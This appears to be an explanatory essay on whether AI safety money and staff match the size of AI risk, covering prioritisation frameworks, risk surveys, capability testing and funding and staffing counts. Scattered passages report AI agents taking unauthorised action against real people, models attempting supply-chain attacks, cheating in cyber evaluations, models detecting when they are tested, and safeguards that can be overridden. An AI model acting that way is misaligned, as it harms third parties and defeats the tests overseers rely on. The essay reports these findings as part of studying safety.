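# Do Resources for AI Safety Match the Size of the Risk?

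## What would it mean for safety resources to track AI risk?

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The work can be technical, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release or training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. It can also be political, such as drafting laws or negotiating agreements between states. People who measure the size of the field include different kinds of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers technical research but not policy research.

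The dangers fall roughly into misuse, loss of control and accidents. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI tool, from fraud and cyberattacks to biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Accidents are unintended malfunctions, such as invented facts, faulty code or bad medical advice. Casper and Mindermann write that by July 2026, several developers' tests could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and models that can detect when they are being tested had become a practical obstacle to safety testing. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of very many deaths, including harm that falls short of extinction. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's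 prospects.

The field's resources are money, working time and computing power (compute). Philanthropic donors fund independent research groups, and governments run testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Companies also employ safety teams, especially the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known). These companies also pay for capability research, which makes models more powerful, and Casper and Mindermann judge that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. But comparing the two budgets doesn't show whether safety resources match the risk, because a safety field far smaller than the industry could be large enough for the danger, and one that matched the industry's spending could still fall short.

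### Level, change and composition

Resources can track a risk in three ways. They track it in level if the total is about right for the danger, in change if the total rises and falls with the danger, and in composition if the money goes to the largest dangers it can reduce. A city's spending on its fire service, for example, could track fire risk in change but not in level or composition. The council might raise the budget whenever builders put up more wooden houses, but still spend only a tenth of what the risk justifies and station every engine in the district with the fewest fires.

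Judging whether safety resources are "about right" requires a standard, and the obvious one is proportion, so that twice the risk calls for twice the money. Bengio and colleagues express something like this when they hope that a clear understanding of AI's risks will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". Proportion is a sensible general attitude, but as a rule for setting budgets it leaves out how much the money can achieve.

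Suppose two disasters would be equally bad, but one has a 10% chance of happening and the other has a 1% chance. The first billion dollars spent on the larger risk lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points, because nobody has found a method that works well. The first billion spent on the smaller risk lowers it by 0.1 points. If there is only one billion to spend, it should go to the smaller risk, where it does ten times as much good, even though the other risk is ten times as large.

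In AI safety, the marginal return is the amount of risk that the next dollar or researcher removes. It usually falls as spending grows, because people take the best opportunities first. Suppose the second billion dollars spent on either risk removes half as much risk as the first, the third removes a third as much as the first, and so on. The tenth billion spent on the smaller risk then removes 0.01 percentage points, the same as the first billion spent on the larger one, so the first nine billion remove more risk if they all go to the smaller risk. With eleven billion dollars, the best division is ten for the smaller risk and one for the larger, which removes about 0.30 percentage points. Dividing the money in proportion to the risks, with ten billion for the larger and one for the smaller, removes about 0.13.

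As a general rule, a budget is well divided when the next dollar would remove the same amount of risk wherever it was spent, assuming, as here, that the harms are equally bad. If it would remove more risk in one place than in another, moving a dollar there lowers the total risk at no extra cost. By the same reasoning, total spending should grow until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability). Economists have tried to estimate where that point lies for preventing human extinction.

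This complicates the test of change. If a risk doubles and the same spending still removes the same fraction of it, each dollar removes twice as much risk as before, so the budget should rise. But a risk can also double because the known methods have stopped working, and then the next dollar may achieve less than it used to. Composition raises a similar problem. Casper and Mindermann report that incidents of AI-generated sexual abuse material have greatly increased, but they describe the science of preventing them as comparatively mature. Progress depends instead on wider adoption of common standards and of safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Funding more basic research because incidents have increased would therefore probably achieve little.

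### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Marginal returns are hard to observe directly, so people who compare problems break them into parts. The best-known way of doing this is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving first created. A quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which a non-profit careers adviser publishes under somewhat different labels (scale, solvability and neglectedness). It multiplies three ratios:

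good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

When importance, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied, their middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Importance is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. It matters because returns fall as resources grow. An extra $1 million doubles the funding of a field that has $1 million, but adds 0.001% to a field that has $100 billion.

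80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same fraction of a problem. Under that assumption, the marginal return is importance times tractability, divided by the money already going to the problem. Returns are equal across problems when each receives money in proportion to its importance times its tractability. Spending in proportion to risk is therefore correct only when all the risks are equally tractable, though it is a reasonable fallback for a funder who has no idea which is more tractable. In the example above, tractability differs greatly. The first billion removes a thousandth of the 10% risk and a tenth of the 1% risk, so the smaller risk is a tenth as important but roughly a hundred times as tractable.

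The usual objection is that people may neglect a problem because they can do little about it. Ageing is the standard example. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, but only a tiny number of institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as placing little value on future generations. The framework accounts for this in principle, since a hopeless problem scores badly on tractability. But tractability has to be guessed, so it is tempting to rely on neglectedness, which can be measured by counting current staff and dollars. A small AI safety budget is therefore weak evidence of underfunding until someone explains why donors, governments and companies would have passed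 over good opportunities.

Falling returns are not guaranteed either. Some problems yield almost nothing until they are fully solved. If a half-finished method for controlling a very capable AI system is worthless, the early dollars spent on it are no more valuable than the late ones, and the small number of people working on it is weak evidence of how much one more could achieve.

The answer also depends on how broadly one defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, such as malaria compared with global health, and that a motivated person can exploit this. AI safety will look much more neglected if one counts only research on loss of control than if one counts every filter on a commercial chatbot. Some work may also improve safety without anyone labelling it as safety work. Most progress on ageing probably comes from general biomedical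 research, and similarly, an engineer who makes a coding assistant more reliable to sell it may also be preventing accidents.

### Safety as a public good

AI safety can be neglected for a bad economic reason even when everybody sees the risk correctly. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, which means that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples of public goods. A satellite network differs because its owner can exclude people, and ocean fish differ because each catch leaves fewer for everyone else. Protection from an AI catastrophe would cover people in every country, whether or not they had paid for it.

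Suppose a safety measure costs a company $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which $5 million would have fallen on the company itself through lawsuits and lost customers. The measure is worth ten times its price to the world, but the company loses $5 million by paying for it, even if everyone has estimated the risk correctly. Bengio and colleagues note that the incentive to pay is weakest where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The benefits of research can also spill over to competitors, who may soon be able to use a finding that one laboratory paid for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats such spillovers, together with large upfront costs, as the standard case for public research grants. Each party can also wait for the others to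 pay, which economists call free-riding.

This predicts that spending will be too low, but not that it will be unrelated to the risk. Assume the logarithmic returns described above, and a payer who receives 5% of the benefit of safety and spends until the next dollar no longer pays for itself. That payer will spend 5% of the right amount. If the risk doubles, the right amount doubles, and so does the payer's budget. Spending could therefore be a twentieth of the right amount and still rise and fall closely with the risk.

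The mix of safety spending would also be skewed, because payers capture a larger share of the benefit for some dangers than for others. A company bears much of the cost when its chatbot insults customers, but only a small fraction if its model contributes to a pandemic, because it cannot lose more than it owns. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines everyday commercial failures. In its mathematical model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots, which bear the cost when the AI gives bad advice. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not return the full gain from its safety work. The paper covers only lower-impact errors and excludes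 catastrophic risks, so it gives reason to expect real private spending on everyday failures, but not on the largest risks.

The public-good argument also has limits. Blomquist and colleagues point out that compute, funding and specialised staff are ordinary scarce goods, and that some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives companies and states a reason to develop them and keep them private. A large actor may also gain enough from a public good to provide it alone, in which case economists call the group "privileged". The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If it received 4% of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe, any measure whose benefit to the world exceeded 25 times its cost would be worth funding from the American budget alone. Blomquist and colleagues caution that great powers acting separately may also race one another and lose part of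 the safety they have paid for.

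## How large is the risk, and can it be measured well enough to compare?

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so estimates of the probability rest mainly on judgement. The best-known come from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. In October 2023 the survey team wrote to everyone whose address they could find, offered $50, and got replies from 15%.

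Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction. The first was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (median 5%, mean 16.2%). The second covered only extinction or disempowerment that results from human inability to control advanced AI (median 10%, mean 19.4%). The third was the same as the first, but with a limit of 100 years (median 5%, mean 14.4%). The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

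Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave the higher median, 10%, perhaps because the wording brought a particular scenario to mind. Other answers varied even more with the framing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance to the full automation of every occupation until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning.

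Another worry is that, with a response rate of 15%, people who fear AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method by the group that runs the survey, answers this fairly well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI did not produce the headline figure. But this doesn't solve the problem of wording, and even a representative sample of researchers could be guessing.

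In the published survey waves of 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers' median probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, even though their forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The *FAQ* lists results from a further wave, run in 2024, as "coming soon".

Smaller surveys show how much the estimates depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard event an adapted version of the first question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably already worried about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with the ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned. This result is harder to interpret, because the arguments may persuade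 people who study them, or only people who already find them plausible may choose to study them.

### Experts and trained forecasters

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by giving participants time, incentives and opponents. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent four months trying to persuade each other. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither side materially changed the other's mind.

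The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor quote the numbers from this 2022 tournament in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more.

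The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of these disagreements came from broader differences in worldview, not just views about AI, which would explain why more debate about AI did so little to narrow the gap.

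Superforecasters have earned some deference on politics, but their record on AI is weaker. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-generated reference page, superforecasters in the tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it isn't direct evidence about whether powerful AI would kill people.

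A newer survey separates how dangerous AI is from how fast it will advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts and superforecasters answered questions in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and a 10% chance if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Some of the disagreement about danger is therefore about how fast AI will advance, which will become clear over the next few years.

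The panel's two groups also agree much more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers for the near future. In its Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. But the study's threshold for a catastrophe was either $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane can exceed, or one million deaths. The earlier panel's threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 800 times as many deaths.

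| Who answered | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) |
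| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | One million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

These figures define the risk differently, so they should not be compared as measurements of the same thing. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because the tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question and their estimates differed by a factor of eight.

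### Can such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They argue that a state needs some justification for a probability before acting on it, and that the usual justifications fail here. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers' past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to damage. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and politics.

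The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record, but success with elections may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical objection. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and lowers the score only slightly each time. Under a common scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the average difference in score is on the order of 0.01². Random variation in the scores is far larger, so telling the two forecasters apart takes about 1/0.01⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate tiny risks and still have an excellent record.

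This objection applies only when rare events are mixed with ordinary ones. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated rare events, and 1% were right, the chance that none of them would happen would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose a habit of overestimating the chance of rare events. But they couldn't establish that someone who is good at judging other rare events is also good at judging extinction from AI.

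Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They don't consider reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who would restrict other people's freedom. They argue that governments should choose policies that help across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they don't count restrictions on AI development among these policies.

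The main reply is that people who refuse to name a probability still rely on one. AI Impacts argues that policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion by a tenth. The programme pays for itself if that chance is above 1%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the programme as poor value is acting as if the chance were below 1%. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts at least let people check who has been right about AI progress.

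Narayanan and Kapoor maintain in their essay that restrictions would increase the risk. A reader commented that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also hard to be confident that they would increase it. Policies should therefore be good ones whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

Both sides are partly right. The estimates are too unstable to fix a budget to within a factor of ten, but that doesn't justify a small budget. The demand for a justification that every reasonable person can accept is also a stronger objection to a ban on open models than to a research grant, which costs taxpayers money but doesn't stop anyone from building anything. And a government can use a range of estimates without claiming to know where in the range the true value lies. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic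 risk from AI, and recommends ways of expressing uncertainty that don't force experts to give a probability.

### Capability tests, incidents and company ratings

Some things related to the risk are easier to observe, and testers can measure them repeatedly. The clearest series of measurements is of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models security puzzles to solve and simulated company networks to break into. It summarises part of the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts.

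In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months at 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Models released in the spring exceeded even the faster trend. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 71.4% of the expert-level puzzles, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports.

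These numbers are far more reliable than any probability of extinction, but they still depend on how AISI runs the tests. Letting models use more computing power changes their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The simulated networks it described in 2026 lacked the active defenders and penalties for triggering alarms that an attacker would face in a well-protected company.

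Recorded incidents come closer to actual harm. During a routine test in 2026, AISI's own AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI traced an attempted supply-chain attack (an attack on software that others rely on) to the model Mythos 5. One such case is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen, but not to estimate how often it does.

Larger counts have other faults. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, but the total includes fraud that involved no AI. Incident counts also rise when more people use AI or more victims report what happened. They may give no warning of the worst dangers, because a technology can have a low death toll until it first causes a disaster.

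The companies' own risk ratings are a third source. Frontier AI companies publish frameworks with thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a model that reaches a threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards. Several developers recently raised their ratings because they could not rule out a high risk of biological misuse. These ratings draw on internal evidence that outsiders rarely see. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, can revise them, and have a commercial interest in the result. A company may also raise a rating because its old tests have become too easy to be informative, even if it hasn't shown that the model would help someone build a weapon.

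### Capability and risk

Risk depends on safeguards, defenses and access as well as capability, so even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. Suppose a model that succeeds in 10% of attempted attacks is replaced by one that succeeds in 30%, while the share of malicious requests that its safeguards block rises from 50% to 90%. Attackers then succeed in 3% of their attempts, down from 5%, although the new model is three times as capable. Defenders can also use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and a company can keep a dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos.

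The calculation reverses if the safeguards are easy to evade. AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, and all were still vulnerable to techniques for overriding their safeguards, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models worked well, but further training might undo it. AISI also found that recent open models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, keeping a model private gives defenders only about half a year to prepare.

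Risk depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A test of hacking skill alone would not reveal this increase.

On balance, the evidence points to a rising risk, most clearly for cyberattacks. AI's cyber capabilities have grown quickly, known safeguards can still be broken, and open models now catch up sooner than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. The evidence that extinction risk is rising is more indirect. Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. AI researchers' median estimate stayed at 5%, but they now expect AI advances sooner. These findings are compatible, because the same total probability over fewer years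 means more risk per year.

### Testing level, change and composition with uncertain numbers

These problems weaken the test of level most. If estimates of the risk range from 0.12% to 20%, we can't tell whether a budget is about right. We could still tell that it is too small if it would fall short even at a risk of 0.12%, or too large if it would be excessive even at 20%.

The test of change requires much less information. If the risk has risen and the available methods still work, safety resources should have risen too, and one can check that without knowing whether the risk started at 0.1% or 10%. The answer will be rough, because nobody knows how much the risk rises when the hacking time horizon doubles. A budget that stayed flat through 2026 would fail the test, but it would be unclear whether one that grew by half had passed.

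A ranking of dangers is enough to start deciding how to divide safety resources among them, and Saeri and colleagues provide one. Their experts rated dangerous capabilities and competition between developers as equally severe, just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks. The experts also estimated each risk on the assumption that people adopt pragmatic safeguards, which gives some evidence of what effort could achieve. Only five risks then stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe, including dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 10% or less, so the experts apparently think these safeguards would reduce that risk by at least six percentage points. A safety field that ignored competition would miss one of the larger reductions available.

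## How much money and how many people go to AI safety?

No agency tracks AI safety funding and staffing, so anyone who wants a total has to add up grants, government budgets and staff lists. Outside the frontier AI companies, most of the money comes from philanthropy. Manifund, a small grant-making platform, regularly updates its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covered 13 funders on 1 November 2026. Their figures add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

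| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its plan for catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate; in June it was finalising over $130m in grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page that has since disappeared |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
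| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Estimates, partly from the year so far |
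| Sum | $566m | $1,852m | Overlaps left in |

Some money is counted twice. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and passed about $2 million of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons, which distributes it to others. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the overall picture, and the ones in its notes are small.

The guesses in the 2026 column matter more. Macroscopic's $100 million also has to pay for its work on animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Its programme includes AI's effects on young people as well as biological and cyber defence. Coefficient Giving's public database showed only about $287 million of grants for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund counts, partly because some of the largest grants were missing. Outsiders can't yet check most of the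 $1.85 billion against published grants.

The table also exaggerates growth. The total more than triples from 2025 to 2026, but $416 million of the 2026 total comes from five funders with no giving or no figure for 2025. Some of them are new, while others were already making grants that the 2025 column omits. Giving by the other eight grows by a factor of about 2.5, from $566 million to about $1.44 billion.

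### One funder's record

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so its own records are the best check on the trend. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's head of grantmaking for these areas reports how much it committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations start). It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

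This was a sudden change. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use more money later. The September post attributes the urgency partly to rapid progress in AI, which led the funder to expect transformative AI sooner. An increase for that reason is the kind of response the test of change is meant to detect. But the post also says that many new donors may be coming, and Coefficient Giving wants to have organisations ready for them to fund, so a higher estimate of the danger isn't the only reason for the increase.

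These figures are also commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. If grantees spent every grant evenly over the year of the commitment and the year after, the 2025 and 2026 commitments would pay for about $680 million of work in 2026, a third less than the headline figure. Spending would still have risen from about $260 million in 2025.

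### Why totals for the same year differ

Even for a single funder in a single year, the total depends on which grants are counted. Coefficient Giving reports $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. Adding security and fieldbuilding brings the 2025 figure to $351 million. Manifund gets $409 million by adding two public grant lists, $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for all global catastrophic risks. The lists also keep changing. The second fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in September 2026, apparently because the funder changed the dates or categories of some grants.

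The other funders in the table gave another $157 million in 2025, which happens to equal Coefficient Giving's technical grants. Nobody has published how much of that money went to technical research. If two fifths did, total funding for technical research in 2025 would be about $0.22 billion. The total rises to $0.51 billion if it also includes Coefficient Giving's security and fieldbuilding grants and everything the other funders gave. The full table adds up to $0.57 billion. Adding $7 million from the Future of Life Institute, which the table omits, and using Longview's $75 million for all causes instead of its $60 million for AI brings the total close to $0.6 billion.

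The same grants can therefore be consistent with 2025 estimates from $0.22 billion to $0.6 billion. The narrow total is a suitable measure of how much research is under way on controlling AI systems. But it is too low as a measure of society's whole effort to prevent harm, because it excludes people who draft laws, train researchers or protect AI models from theft.

Gifts in kind also complicate the total. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed $250 million worth of computing power over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Manifund leaves this out of its table. It comes to $50 million a year, more than most of the listed funders expect to give, but NVIDIA set that value itself, and the computing power is useful only to researchers whose experiments need it.

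### Government budgets

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body for testing advanced AI models. According to its website, it receives £66 million (about $89 million) a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public supercomputers, which the £66 million may not cover.

A larger figure, £240 million, often appears beside this one. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports it as the institute's share of a £2 billion government plan for AI, which Highways Magazine says runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That works out to £60 million a year over four years, which is broadly the same money as the annual budget, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

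In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute without specifying the period it would cover. If the government spreads it over three years, the annual budget will rise by £40 million, or about 60%.

The same package included £165 million to detect and counter biological threats, partly with AI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The £40 million clearly belongs to AI safety. Whether to count the £165 million, which would also help against natural epidemics, depends on whether AI safety includes defences against what people might do with AI. Including both would add £205 million to the British total, well over the extra amount for the institute.

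The American counterpart is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government recently renamed it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current budget at $11.0 million, slightly above the $10 million in most accounts. The $10 million figure comes from Congress, which set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI and, according to Federal Budget IQ, "up to" $10 million for new work through the centre. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of the House of Representatives, cites the same two sums. The $55 million covers AI research and measurement in general, so not all of it should be counted as safety money.

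The centre also received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A budget that stays flat for three years while AI systems become much better at hacking fails the test of change. The government has acknowledged part of the problem by requesting $28.0 million for the next fiscal year, according to Gates and Szakal. They list the request's purpose first as speeding up innovation and spreading American AI, and only then as testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. A bill in the House would provide $20 million a year, and its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

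The centre has other problems besides money. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (November 2026) found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A larger budget alone would not make its research public again.

Together the British and American institutes cost about $100 million a year, while the philanthropists in Manifund's table expect to give more than eighteen times as much in 2026. Governments would normally fund a public good like this. The comparison somewhat understates government spending because it leaves out the European Union's AI Office, research grants from science and defence agencies, and officials who work on AI in ordinary ministries. But even if these cost several times as much as the two institutes, private donors would still pay for most of the work outside companies.

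### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the most detailed count of people working on AI safety. It counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one. McAleese had estimated 400 FTEs in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The 2025 estimate was 1,100, with about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

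McAleese listed around 70 technical and 45 to 49 non-technical organisations. He estimated how many people to count at each one from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and he describes these estimates as intuitive guesses. The total of 1,100 includes about 110 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, though several readers thought the numbers for the companies were too low.

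A staff list misses people who work on AI safety at organisations with another purpose. For example, a university professor who spends half her time trying to make language models honest may not appear. Readers also pointed out that many Chinese groups were absent. Some entries for well-known organisations look low too. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had about 18 technical FTEs, but the list gives it 10. McAleese gives the UK AI Security Institute 50 technical staff, half of what the institute now reports, although some of the difference may be due to later growth.

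The list also overcounts some institutes. It includes 25 people from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of the centre thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of transformative AI. The total is probably still too low, because the list overcounts only a few broad institutes but leaves out whole groups of people.

The funding figures also suggest that donors are paying many people who aren't on the list. Without the staff of the four companies and government bodies, the list has about 850 people. Dividing the $566 million of philanthropic giving in 2025 among them would give each about $660,000, far more than it usually costs to employ someone at a charity or a university. Multi-year grants, computing costs and stipends for trainees explain only part of the gap. The missing people may include some who trained at MATS, a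 programme for safety researchers. Coefficient Giving describes several MATS cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and MATS reports that over 80% of its former participants now work full-time in AI safety and security. A few years of such cohorts would make up a large part of a field of only 1,100 people.

The field's growth rate is also hard to determine. Going from 400 to 1,100 people in three years means growth of about 40% a year, but the later list is also more complete. The founding dates in McAleese's tables help separate real growth from more complete counting. Technical organisations founded in 2023 or later employ about 240 people, which explains most of the increase in technical staff from 300 to 600, so that doubling is fairly credible. The fivefold growth in non-technical staff is not credible. Non-technical organisations founded in 2023 or later employ about 195 people and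 older ones employ nearly 300, but the 2022 estimate for all non-technical work was only 100. Either the older organisations tripled their staff in three years or, more likely, the 2022 estimate missed many of the people working there.

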